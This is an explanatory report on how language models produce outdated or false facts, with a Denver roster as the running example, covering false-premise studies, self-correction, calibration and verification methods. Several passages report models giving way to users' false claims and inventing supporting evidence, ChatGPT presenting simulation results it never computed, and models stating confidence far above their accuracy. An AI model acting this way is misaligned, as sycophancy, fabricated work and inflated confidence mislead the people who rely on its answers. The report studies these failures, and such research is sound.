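| Strength of presupposition | Sample question | GPT-OSS 20B | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
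| Neutral | "Can you check whether Russell Wilson still plays for Denver?" | 78.8% | 84.0% |
| Mild | "I hear Wilson still plays for Denver. Can you tell me more?" | 68.7% | 79.2% |
| Unequivocal | "Everyone knows Wilson still plays for Denver. What evidence backs this up?" | 63.4% | 76.4% |
| Writing request | "I've read that Wilson still plays for Denver. Could you help me write an article confirming it?" | 50.2% | 70.3% |
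| Writing demand | "Write a report confirming that Wilson still plays for Denver." | 29.6% | 58.8% |

GPT-OSS evidently had enough information to reject many of the claims it accepted under pressure, since the claims were the same at every level of pressure. With reasoning on, the six models left 26–42% of false presuppositions unchallenged, and 37–70% of those at the strongest level. These figures count neutral responses as well as agreement.

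Reasoning raised each model's overall accuracy. The smallest gain was Qwen 3 32B's, from 68.9% to 70.9%, and the largest was GPT-OSS 20B's, from 54.2% to 65.7%. But when users asked for an article supporting a false claim, Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected the claim less often with reasoning (68.1%) than without it (73.6%). Models also gave fewer neutral responses when they reasoned. That improved their scores on claims with a clear answer, but on partly true claims Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy fell from 18.5% to 5.0%.

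To see how the failures arose, the researchers read 240 responses in which GPT-OSS 20B or Qwen 3 32B had supported a false claim, and the reasoning behind them. They drew 30 failures per model from each of the four levels above neutral. In 57% of the cases, the model had expressed uncertainty somewhere in its reasoning. The paper reports that "in 82% of these instances" the model made minor errors while assembling evidence, and that these errors spread through later steps and led to a coherent, confident and wrong conclusion.

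The phrase "these instances" is ambiguous. If it means the cases with expressed uncertainty, mentioned just before, the pattern occurred in about 112 of the 240 responses, or 47%. If it means all the failures, the pattern occurred in about 197. The paper gives no count that would settle this. The pattern was common under either reading, but the 82% figure is safe to quote only with a note about the ambiguity.

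Models selected supporting evidence, left out contrary evidence or misrepresented facts in 43% of the 240 cases. In about 12% they made up evidence, almost always when the user had asked for a piece of writing. All 240 responses were failures, so without successful responses for comparison, the analysis can't show how often a model makes a similar small error and still reaches the right answer.

### Can a reasoning model repair an early mistake?

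A reasoning model can write a wrong step and correct it before giving its final answer, an opportunity GPT-4 lacked when it began its answer with "No". Several groups of researchers have tested this by planting errors and measuring how often models recover.

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, compared how models treat the same error in two places. He put a mistake such as "The answer is 3", in reply to 1 + 1, either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own response. He then measured how often the model went on to reach the right answer. His "blind spot" score is

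1 − (accuracy when the error is the model's own) / (accuracy when the error is the user's).

For example, a model that corrects 80% of the user's errors but only 28% of its own has a blind spot of 65%. The average blind spot for 14 open models without reasoning was 64.5%. These models often corrected the same error when it came from the user, so they had the knowledge to correct it but did not use it. Reasoning models had a small blind spot or none, and some corrected their own errors slightly more often than the user's.

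Training data explains much of the difference. Tsui counted words such as "wait" and "however", which often introduce a correction. The typical example had none in ordinary instruction data, but 30 and 170 in two collections of text written by reasoning models. Training a small Llama model on 5,306 reasoning examples from one of these collections cut its blind spot by 76%. Adding "Wait" after a model's mistake cut the blind spot by 89.3% on average, without any training.

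The 64.5% applies to errors that Tsui planted, most of them in arithmetic or mathematics. When he showed models mistakes they had made naturally, they caught only 4.3–10.8%. The models had the knowledge to catch at least that share, but many of the mistakes they missed may involve things they didn't know.

Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) report the most favourable evidence for reasoning models in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* They interrupted correct reasoning by nine open models at five points and inserted a disturbance, such as a false mathematical fact or a wrong step. The model then continued eight times from each interruption. In most conditions, more than half of the continuations still reached the right answer for nearly all problems. Recovery was weaker when the disturbance came early and when the model was very small.

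Recovery often began with an expression of doubt. After a false statement about multiplying by nine, one model continued, "Wait, no, that's not quite right", and returned to the equation in the question. A planted false fact made the remaining reasoning 11–21% longer in seven of the nine models, so checking added a modest amount of text. In this experiment, models were worse at catching mistakes when the reasoning was more polished. The most consistently harmful change was having another model rewrite the reasoning in smoother prose, which added no errors. It cut the share of sentences expressing doubt to about half its usual level, and the tested models then reached fewer right answers.

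Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, reached a much less favourable result with models from the same DeepSeek-R1-Distill family. They started a model's reasoning with a long passage written by another model. Some passages solved a different question, and others solved the right question wrongly. Accuracy fell sharply, by as much as 92% of its original value. Adding "But wait, let me think again" helped, but accuracy after a wrong solution was still at most about half of what the models achieved from scratch.

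The largest model, the 70B, usually identified an irrelevant passage when asked directly whether the passage addressed the question. The researchers read 30 of its failures to see why it still followed such passages. In 29, it had stopped at least once to re-examine its work, but it checked only the current line of reasoning and did not detect that it was solving the wrong problem. A model that rechecked lines 4 to 6 of the Denver plan but not line 1 would fail in much the same way.

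The two studies differ mainly in how much help the model had in recovering from the error. Von Recum and colleagues changed a step or two in the model's own work, on problems that every tested model had already solved. The model could still see the original question and the earlier correct steps, which contradicted the error. Yang and colleagues replaced the beginning of the model's work with another model's, often including a finished wrong answer. An early false premise in an ordinary answer is somewhere in between, because the model wrote it in its own style but may have no earlier correct steps to return to.

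*PHRBench* (2026) tests how models handle false premises in chemistry, biomedicine, physics and programming. It adds either a true statement or one of several false ones to each of 460 questions, making 4,820 versions. Across 18 models, accuracy was 7.7 percentage points lower with a false statement than with a true one. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell the most, from 61.6% to 44.7%. It explicitly corrected the false premise in only 3.7% of responses, accepted it in 41.1% and worked around it in the rest. Its responses averaged only about 45 tokens, so it may have rejected some premises without writing a correction.

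The results only partly support the researchers' conclusion that stronger models can be more vulnerable to false context. Among the Qwen2.5 models, the smallest dropped 4 points from 24.6% and the largest dropped 8 points from 52.2%, so each lost about 15–16% of its correct answers. Explicit corrections became much more common with size, rising from 7.6% to 26.5% in that family and reaching 39.1% in the largest Qwen3 model. But even that model both corrected the premise and reached the right answer in only about a quarter of its responses.

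Reasoning sometimes makes a false belief more elaborate. In *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (2026), researchers planted the idea of an antibiotic in a small reasoning model when the user had asked for a haiku about a quark. Even after a warning about the true topic, the model reasoned that the user had first asked about a quark and then corrected the request. The user had made no correction, but the model wrote a haiku about the antibiotic.

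None of these experiments planted an outdated roster fact. A mathematical error tends to produce a contradiction, such as an equation that no longer matches the problem. If a model writes that Wilson is Denver's quarterback, nothing in the question contradicts the claim, and the model's old training text supports it. Sathyanathan and colleagues similarly suggest that factual questions give a model fewer signals to backtrack than mathematics does. Models therefore probably recover from roster errors less often than the high recovery rates in mathematics suggest.

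### Does reasoning make factual answers more accurate?

Even if a model fails to repair its errors, reasoning could prevent more errors than it causes. Calderon and colleagues found that thinking helps models recall facts they have stored but cannot reach directly. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues investigated how this works in *Thinking to Recall* (2026), using models whose reasoning they could switch on or off.

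Reasoning raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy from 20.6% to 27.9% on SimpleQA-Verified, a set of 1,000 hard factual questions, and from 45.7% to 56.9% on EntityQuestions, a set of simple questions built from templates. Part of the gain came from extra computation alone, since accuracy still rose to 26.2% and 55.4% when the researchers replaced the reasoning with repetitions of "Let me think." The content of the reasoning also mattered, especially over repeated attempts. For example, the model gave the wrong name for the tenth king of Nepal when it answered directly, but the right one after listing the earlier kings.

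Recalling related facts is risky because some may be false. The researchers used a version of the model with web search to check the facts in 100 reasoning traces for each question. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of traces whose facts were all correct ended in the right answer, compared with 26.4% of traces with at least one false fact. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

Those gaps overstate the damage done by a false fact, because hard questions produce both more false facts and more wrong answers. When the researchers compared traces for the same question, the gap was smaller but still there. Keeping only traces whose facts were all correct raised accuracy on SimpleQA-Verified from 27.9% to 31.3%. False intermediate facts therefore seem to have lowered accuracy by less than reasoning as a whole raised it.

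However, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) found in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* that longer thinking brought little or no steady gain in accuracy for most of the 14 reasoning models they tested without access to outside sources. It often increased the share of questions answered wrongly. On SimpleQA, this share rose by more than 15 percentage points for GPT-5 mini and by 25 for gpt-oss-20b.

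Most of the change in errors came from whether the models answered at all. For gpt-oss-20b, 95% of the new errors on SimpleQA were on questions it had declined when it thought less. Longer thinking reduced errors in Grok-3 mini, but 93% of the improvement came from declining to answer rather than answering correctly. Longer thinking cannot add a fact missing from the weights, so after a certain point it mostly changes whether the model guesses.

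The researchers also describe a pattern like confirmation bias, the human habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes. In one trace, gpt-oss-20b moved from "maybe in 2005" to "I am fairly sure it's 2005" after inventing details that supported this incorrect date. As further evidence, they report that the wrong final answer first appeared 46% of the way through the reasoning at low effort, but 17% of the way through at high effort. This evidence is weaker than it seems because the reasoning was more than eight times as long at high effort, so the wrong answer may have appeared after more reasoning, not less.

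Studies disagree on whether training models to reason makes them hallucinate more. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) compares several models before and after reasoning training and finds much higher rates of hallucination afterwards on three tests. In a sample of 200 errors from one test, most came from an incorrect reasoning step. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) finds the problem greatest in models with incomplete post-training. Models trained only on examples of reasoning, or only by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, could make more factual errors than models without reasoning. Combining the two methods helped. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, describes the evidence for more hallucination as growing, but still disputed for models with complete post-training.

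Much of the disagreement comes from different comparisons. Switching reasoning on in the same model usually improves recall, and Zhao, Hooi and Ng accept that it can beat answering directly, but extending an already long train of thought often adds little. Comparing a reasoning model with an earlier model also includes the effects of every other change made during training. The choice of measure matters too, because a model that declines fewer questions can give both more right answers and more wrong ones. For a roster question, reasoning may recover a transfer that the model has stored, but otherwise it mainly gives the model more opportunity to draw further conclusions from the wrong club.

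### How the risk grows with the number of premises

Most useful answers depend on several facts. If a conclusion needs five facts, and the assistant has an independent 95% chance of getting each one right, the chance that it gets all five right is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. Almost one such answer in four would rest on at least one false premise.

| Facts needed | Each 90% reliable | Each 95% reliable | Each 99% reliable |
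|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 95% | 99% |
| 5 | 59% | 77% | 95% |
| 10 | 35% | 60% | 90% |
| 20 | 12% | 36% | 82% |

If an assistant names each of an American football team's 11 offensive starters with 95% reliability, a plan that depends on all 11 has every name right only about 57% of the time. That is the chance that all the premises are true. The conclusion might still be right by luck despite a false premise, or wrong despite true premises because a later step is faulty.

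Errors about a roster are rarely independent, because they often share a cause. If a model's information about Denver dates from 2023, it may be wrong about both the quarterback and several of his teammates. Depending on how the errors are related, five facts that are each right 95% of the time are all right in 75% to 95% of answers. The figure is 95% if the facts are always all right or all wrong together. It falls to 75% if no two errors ever occur in the same answer, because each fact is then wrong in a different 5% of answers.

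Snowballing creates a different kind of dependence, in which one error makes the next more likely. Suppose each fact has a 95% chance of being right if all the earlier ones are right. The chance of getting all five right is still 77%, whatever happens after a first mistake. In this case, snowballing adds errors to answers that already have one, without increasing the number of answers with an error, so the average fact is less than 95% reliable.

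The biography study by Zhao, Liu and colleagues gives a rough measure of how strongly errors cluster when facts do not build on one another. The correlation between errors in neighbouring facts was about 0.1, and it was close to zero for facts further apart. If 9% of facts are wrong overall, a correlation of 0.1 means that the fact after an error is wrong about 18% of the time, or twice as often as usual. Errors should cluster more in a tactical plan, where later statements depend on earlier ones, but the study did not test such plans.

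Assigning every fact the same reliability is also a simplification. In the same study, the share of correct facts fell from 94.5% in biographies of about 100 words to 90.5% in those of about 500. The researchers attribute most of this decline to the model exhausting its most reliable facts and turning to less certain ones. An assistant asked for a longer analysis of a team may likewise move from the quarterback, who appears in thousands of articles, to reserves about whom it has much less information.

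## Can the wording or stated confidence of an answer reveal the error?

In early 2026, a basketball writer asked ChatGPT to simulate the National Basketball Association (NBA) season 10,000 times and report which team won the title most often. ChatGPT replied with a table of exact results, which appears in FanSided's *NBA Hallucinations*. The Boston Celtics won 2,236 titles, the Denver Nuggets 1,687 and the Milwaukee Bucks 1,431. Milwaukee had lost more games than it won that season. The Detroit Pistons, who had the league's best record, were missing from the table.

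The writer then told ChatGPT to pretend it had a more complex model. The second reply mentioned efficiency projections, an "injury volatility index" and a new win probability for each playoff series. The ranking hardly changed. Boston and Denver were still first and second, Milwaukee and the Oklahoma City Thunder swapped third and fourth place, and Detroit was still missing. When the writer asked whether the formula was made up, ChatGPT replied that it had been pretending and had not run the 10,000 trials.

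Only the second request invited ChatGPT to pretend. In both tables the titles add up to exactly 10,000, so checking the arithmetic would not have revealed any error. The writer had reason to be suspicious only because Detroit was first in the real standings, which were not part of the reply.

### Can readers tell from the text?

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024), published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* (UC Irvine, 2025), measured how well people can judge an answer by reading it. The 301 participants read a model's answers to exam or trivia questions, usually with an explanation, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, which they calculated from its token probabilities and did not show to the participants.

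One of their measures, the AUC (area under the curve), is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgement scores 1. The internal confidence of the three models, GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o, scored between 0.75 and 0.78, while participants who read the models' ordinary explanations scored about 0.59 or 0.60. The models' probabilities therefore contained a fair amount of information about which answers were wrong, but readers got little of it from the explanations.

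A second experiment varied explanation length. For the trivia questions, long explanations had a median of 95 words and short ones had a median of 24, while a third version gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure". Participants trusted answers more when the explanations were longer, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Participants' average AUC across the three models was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no explanation.

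Wording helped when it matched the model's internal confidence. Participants thought an answer was less likely to be correct when it began with "I am not sure" than when it began with "I am sure". Their judgements became noticeably more accurate when the researchers kept only the responses in which the phrase matched the model's probabilities. Like any method based on those probabilities, this would not help with an outdated fact.

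These models are old, and the researchers chose questions that covered the range of confidence evenly, so the models were right on only 50–63% of them. Participants had little expertise and agreed not to look up the trivia answers. But a larger and more recent experiment found much the same weakness. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) showed each of 5,151 American chatbot users a screenshot of one question and its answer, about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Users rated the answer's accuracy from 1 to 5, and the average was 3.78 for right answers and 3.63 for wrong ones. The wrong medical answer was almost identical to the right one, except that it gave a starting dose of 500 mg instead of 100 mg.

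Many of the screenshots also included a sign of the chatbot's confidence, such as a "high confidence" label or "30%". The researchers paired both high and low confidence with right and wrong answers. Signs of high confidence raised the average accuracy rating from 3.62 to 3.77, about as much as a correct answer did. In separate interviews with eight users, some understood a confidence percentage as the chance that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, and one thought high confidence meant the chatbot had already checked the answer.

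Practice helps only if people find out when they were wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants discuss five reasoning questions with an assistant instructed to argue for a particular answer. Participants who saw the correct answer after each conversation learned to trust the helpful assistant more, following it 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21%. Without this feedback, an assistant that had always been wrong persuaded people 48% of the time, compared with 38% for one that had always been right. The researchers treat the two as equally persuasive.

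Jones and colleagues chose hard questions. In a preliminary test, people answered 47% of the two-option questions correctly, so participants had little knowledge to resist a bad argument with. A fan who follows a team closely should do better, but feeling knowledgeable is not enough. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), users who trusted a chatbot more did worse on the questions it got wrong, and so did users who considered themselves familiar with the topic.

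### Calibration

An assistant can also state its confidence as a number, because the user asks for one or the developer displays it. The number is useful if it is well calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the assistant is right. If a well-calibrated assistant states 80% confidence in each of 100 answers, about 80 of them will be right.

The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the answers into bins by stated confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers:

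ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |confidence_b − accuracy_b|

Here n is the total number of answers and n_b is the number in bin b. Suppose an assistant answers 20 roster questions. It states 95% confidence in ten answers and gets seven of them right. It states 65% confidence in the other ten and gets six right.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Share right | Gap | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
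| 95% | 10 | 70% | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| 65% | 10 | 60% | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.025 |

The ECE is 0.125 + 0.025 = 0.15, so stated confidence differs from accuracy by 15 percentage points on average.

An assistant can have a low ECE even if its stated confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Suppose it states 95% confidence in each of its answers to 100 roster questions and gets 95 right. Its ECE is zero, but the five wrong answers may all concern players who changed clubs after the training cut-off. Its AUC is 0.5 because the user sees the same 95% beside right and wrong answers.

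In a 2025 study, psychologists at Carnegie Mellon University compared the confidence of people and four language models before and after they answered trivia questions, identified sketches, and predicted NFL games and Academy Award winners. *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, Bittel's account for the university, reports that both groups expected to do better than they did. Afterwards, people lowered their estimates. Trent Cash, the lead author, gave the example of someone who expects 18 right answers, gets 15 and then estimates 16. The models tended not to lower their estimates, and some became more overconfident. Gemini predicted it would identify about 10 of 20 sketches, identified fewer than one on average, and then estimated that it had identified more than 14.

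Gemini's result is an extreme case from an older model. The researchers collected data over two years as the companies updated their products, and they found overconfidence throughout, although Anthropic's Sonnet was less overconfident than the others. Danny Oppenheimer, a co-author, said that an assistant asked for the population of London would have searched the web and been right and well calibrated. The study's tasks mostly involved things a search could not settle, such as future events.

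### A small model that is almost always confident

Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026), in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, audited the roughly 3-billion-weight language model that Apple lets app developers run on its devices. They asked it 110 questions with false premises, such as questions about a property of something that does not exist. It made up an answer to 69.1% of them, with a stated confidence of at least 80 out of 100, and declined to answer or challenged the premise in the rest. Three other small models made up answers to 7–26% of the same questions.

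On ordinary factual questions, the Apple model's stated confidence averaged 98.8 out of 100. Its expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 70.1 points, so it was right less than a third of the time. Its confidence had an AUC of 0.47, which means that when a right answer was compared with a wrong one, the wrong answer was slightly more likely to have the higher confidence.

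The researchers then tested whether anything else on the screen could reveal the errors. They took 3,019 short answers that the model had given with high confidence, of which 858 were right, and measured 15 features that a user could see, including length, readability, hedging phrases and stated confidence. A program trained to separate right from wrong answers using these features reached an AUC of only 0.55. Similar programs for the other three small models reached between 0.54 and 0.64.

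The factual test counted an answer as right only if it matched the reference answer after minor tidying. Some answers in the "wrong" group may therefore have been correct but worded differently, which would make the two groups look more alike than they were. The answers were also short, and a full-page analysis has more room for hedges and contradictions, so the result applies best to the single factual statement that such an analysis depends on.

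### Calibration of frontier models

Larger models are often better calibrated, but the results vary greatly with the task. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) asked six leading models 41 questions about a set of invented financial documents, three times each. When only the relevant documents were available, GPT-5.6 Sol stated a confidence of at least 90 out of 100 for all 123 answers. Its stated confidence averaged 98.5, but only 82.9% of its answers were right. The stated confidence of Anthropic's Fable 5 varied more. Its 97 answers at 90 or above had an average confidence of 94.5, and 94.8% of them were right, but only 65% of its 20 answers between 80 and 89 were right. Applying the ECE formula to these counts gives about 0.16 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.05 for Fable 5.

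In a harder version with many irrelevant documents, the six models stated a confidence of at least 80 for 72% of their wrong answers. That share fell to about half under a provisional rescoring, which accepted some correct answers that the original grader had rejected. No model declined to answer, but the test gave no credit for declining. It was a small test by a single author at a company. The models had documents to read, so it does not measure closed-book recall.

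For closed-book facts, the closest evidence comes from *MSQA* (2026), a set of short factual questions drawn from many languages and cultures. Most of the tested models were right only 20–50% of the time when they stated more than 90% confidence. GPT-5.2 had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.34, and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.39. Models of the same generation were much better calibrated on a proof task in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), where GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 had errors of 0.12 or 0.13.

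A model that does well on easier mathematics can still be poorly calibrated on open problems. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to resolve 87 open conjectures in geometric analysis. Its average stated chance of success was 61.7%, but it resolved 10.3% of them.

| Model | Task | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Financial questions, relevant documents supplied | 0.05 |
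| GPT-5.6 Sol | Financial questions, relevant documents supplied | 0.16 |
| GPT-5.2 | Proofs | 0.12 |
| GPT-5.2 | Short facts from many cultures | 0.34 |
| Gemini 3.1 | Proofs | 0.12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Short facts from many cultures | 0.39 |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra | Open conjectures | 0.51 |

The studies used different bins and prompts, so small differences in the table mean little. But the gap in calibration between proofs and short facts is large, and a roster question asks for a short fact. A model's good calibration in one field therefore isn't evidence that its confidence about a team's roster is reliable.

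ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, used another measure, the Brier score. It is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong answer at 95% confidence adds 0.9025 before averaging, and a right one adds only 0.0025. Always stating 25% and guessing at random among four options would score 0.1875. On 200 multiple-choice questions, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103, and a volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, which is far worse than random guessing with honest confidence.

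Some questions could be answered only by someone who had been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026. The better models usually stated about 25% confidence on these, so stated confidence can reflect some gaps in a model's knowledge. The Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration, so a model can score well partly by answering more questions correctly.

### Asking the same question again

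A model that has no firm answer to a question may answer differently each time. Cicek, Ulu and colleagues (2025), in *Unstable Intelligence*, tested this with 719 hypotheses from business research papers. They asked ChatGPT ten times, with an identical prompt, whether each hypothesis was true or false, and compared the answers with the papers' findings. They used GPT-3.5 in 2024 and GPT-5 mini in 2025.

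| Result over ten identical prompts | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Right all ten times | 66.3% | 72.9% |
| Wrong all ten times | 13.9% | 13.9% |
| Some right, some wrong | 19.8% | 13.2% |

Washington State University's *AI gets a D* quotes Mesut Cicek, the lead author, as saying that several hypotheses received five answers of "true" and five of "false". A user who asked only once would have seen no sign that the answers varied.

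Asking ChatGPT about each hypothesis ten times revealed unstable answers but missed many errors. In 2025, it gave the same answer all ten times for 86.8% of the hypotheses, and about 84% of those answers were right. Accuracy across all answers was 80%, so discarding the inconsistent answers would have raised it by only about four percentage points.

One reason is that ChatGPT tended to answer "true". It was right on only 16.4% of the hypotheses that the research had not supported. Its overall accuracy could reach 80% only if at least 76% of the hypotheses were supported, so a program that always answered "true" would have scored at least 76%. A constant bias like this produces consistent answers whether they are right or wrong. As Cicek and colleagues acknowledge, the published findings are also an imperfect answer key, because a study can reach a false result.

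True-or-false answers are easy to compare, but free text is not. "Denver" and "He plays for the Broncos" give the same answer in different words. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, solved this problem by comparing meanings. Their method has four steps:

1. Ask the model the same question several times, with some randomness in how it picks tokens. The main experiments used ten answers.
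2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question, which a second language model judges.
3. Estimate the probability P(c) of each group c. The full method adds up the token-based probabilities of the answers in the group. A simpler version, which works when those probabilities are unavailable, uses the group's share of the answers.
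4. Calculate the semantic entropy, SE = −Σ P(c) ln P(c). It is zero if all the answers mean the same thing, and it rises as they spread over more groups.

The table applies the simpler version to three invented sets of answers about which club a player belonged to in January 2026.

| Player | Ten answers | Semantic entropy | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little-known reserve | Chicago 4, Detroit 3, Dallas 2, Houston 1 | 1.28 | At most 4 of 10 |
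| Bo Nix | Denver 10 | 0 | Yes |
| Russell Wilson | Denver 10 | 0 | No |

The high entropy is a useful warning in the reserve's case. Farquhar and colleagues call such errors confabulations, meaning answers that are wrong and arbitrary. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy separated right from wrong answers with an average AUC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for a measure of variation in the exact wording. The models were open ones from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, all now old.

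The method can also check longer texts. Farquhar and colleagues split GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into 150 factual claims. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. Claims with a high average entropy were more likely to be false. In a tactical plan, the claim that Wilson is Denver's quarterback could become the question "Who is Denver's quarterback?"

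Repeated sampling greatly reduced the Apple model's inventions. Pandey and colleagues drew five answers to each question and had the system decline to respond if the answers differed too much. On a subset of 76 false-premise questions, confident inventions fell from 75.0% to 2.6%. On 103 factual questions, confident errors fell from 57.3% to 4.9%, but correct answers also fell, from 42.7% to about 23%, because the system answered only 28.2% of the questions. Five samples also take about five times as much computation as one.

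The two Denver rows in the table show the method's limit. Farquhar and colleagues say that it does not suit consistent errors learned from training data, and an outdated club is often such an error. If a model names Denver as Wilson's club with probability 0.95, the chance that ten independent samples all give Denver is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. At 0.99 it is about 90%. Agreement between samples shows that the model's answer is stable, but checking whether it is still true requires an outside source.

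Sampling several answers may catch an outdated fact if the model has also learned the newer one. If a model gives Denver a probability of 0.6 and the Giants 0.4, ten samples will almost certainly include both. The disagreement would give the user a reason to look up the answer, although the outdated club would probably still appear more often.

Asking assistants from different companies has a similar weakness, because models trained on much the same text can make the same mistakes. Sánchez compared which questions the six models got right when the relevant documents were mixed with irrelevant ones. The average correlation between pairs of models was 0.43, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match. It fell to 0.21 under the provisional rescoring, so the models' errors still overlapped, but the amount of overlap depended on the grading. The supplied documents contained the answers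 to those questions. On a closed-book question about Wilson, old articles linking him with Denver could lead several assistants to the same wrong club.

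## What does a roster check show, and what does it not show?

A reader who cannot judge an answer from its prose can still check one of its facts against a record in a few minutes. How much the reader learns depends mostly on which fact they pick and how they ask about it.

### Checking one answer

Take the constructed plan for Denver's offense in January 2026, which named Russell Wilson as the quarterback and built the rest of its advice on his long passes. A reader could check it as follows:

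1. List the facts that the conclusion depends on. Here these are who the quarterback is and which throws he makes best. If the plan also mentions when the stadium opened, nothing depends on that.
2. Choose one of these facts to test.
3. Get the assistant's version. If the answer already states the fact, copy the sentence. If not, ask in a new conversation, without mentioning the expected answer.
4. Compare it with an official source of the same date, such as the club's roster page.
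5. Classify any error as outdated, omitted or invented.
6. Correct the fact and see whether the conclusion survives.

The best fact to test is exact, has changed recently, is hard to guess and matters to the conclusion. If the fact is exact, it is clear whether the assistant's answer is right. The change needs to be recent because an assistant with three-year-old information will still correctly name the club of a player who has been there for ten years. A random guess is right half the time on a yes-or-no question, but only about 3% of the time when the answer is one of the NFL's 32 clubs. A fact with all four properties can be hard to find, since the latest roster changes often involve reserves who hardly affect the plan. In that case, someone who wants to use the plan should test the assistant on the fact that matters most to it, such as who the quarterback is.

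The source must cover the date of the answer. Wilson retired in 2026, so an answer from October 2025 that placed him with the Giants was right at the time but would look wrong against a current roster. To check an old answer, the reader needs a saved copy of the roster or a dated record of transactions.

| Error | How to recognise it | Example for Denver in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated | The statement was true at an earlier date | The answer names Wilson as the quarterback |
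| Omitted | The record includes someone the answer leaves out | A list of the club's quarterbacks leaves out Jarrett Stidham |
| Invented | The statement was never true | The answer names a quarterback who never belonged to the club |

An outdated name suggests that the assistant's other information about the team is just as old, so the coach and the other starters are worth checking next. An invented name is more likely to be a guess, and it doesn't show how old the assistant's information is. One outdated fact can also cause two errors, since an assistant that still lists Wilson as Denver's quarterback may leave out Bo Nix. A reply of "I don't know" should be counted separately because it gives the user nothing false to plan around.

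The reader can check whether the plan still makes sense by replacing Wilson with Nix and rereading it. The advice to throw long and keep an extra blocker was based on Wilson's best throws, so it is now unsupported. To keep that advice, the reader would have to find out which throws Nix makes best.

### A question with one settled answer

A check also needs a question with an answer that nobody can reasonably dispute. *How does AI do on Baseball-Brothers-Pitchers* (bill g, 2026) describes a homework exercise in which he asked a graduate class which pair of brothers had won the most games as baseball pitchers. He was curious how ChatGPT would do, and told the students to report which tools they had used. The students gave 13 different answers. By his count, seven submissions were wrong on any reading, seven were defensible and one was right.

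The question was ambiguous. Many people date modern baseball from 1900, but some students named the Clarkson brothers, who played in the 1880s, and there were three of them. Christy and Henry Mathewson held the record until 1973 with 373 wins, but Christy had all of them, so it is unclear whether the brothers count as a pair. Gaylord and Jim Perry then reached 374, and the Niekro brothers later passed them. Because the record changed hands, someone using an answer key even a week out of date could have marked the Perrys wrong when they were the correct answer.

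The students chose their own tools, so the exercise does not measure any one assistant. The seven defensible answers are also weak evidence about factual recall, because a reader who accepts pitchers from before 1900 would score them differently. A better question would be, "Counting only major-league games from 1900 to 2025, and only brothers who each won at least one, which two brothers had the most wins between them?"

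Researchers who write thousands of list questions use the same remedy. For *ListQA*, Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran (2026) told their question writers to add dates wherever an answer might change. For example, a writer would ask which branches of a cafe chain opened from 2000 to 2024, instead of where the chain has branches. The researchers audited 481 of their reference answers and found errors in eight, mostly from ambiguous wording rather than wrong facts.

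"Who is Denver's quarterback?" is ambiguous too. It could mean the usual starter, everyone on the roster who plays the position, or the substitute who took over after Nix's injury. "Who started at quarterback for Denver in its last game of the 2025 regular season?" has one answer, which is in the official record of that game.

### Scoring a list

A whole roster tests more than one name does, but an answer can then be partly right. Precision and recall measure its two kinds of error. Let G be the set of names the assistant gives and T the set of true names. Then

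precision = |G ∩ T| / |G| and recall = |G ∩ T| / |T|,

where |G ∩ T| is the number of names in both sets. Precision falls when the list includes people who don't belong, and recall falls when it leaves out people who do. The F1 score combines the two as their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). *Retrieval-Constrained Decoding Reveals Underestimated Parametric Knowledge in Language Models (2025)* applies these measures to questions such as which teams Lionel Messi has played for, where an exact-match test would treat three teams out of four as a complete failure.

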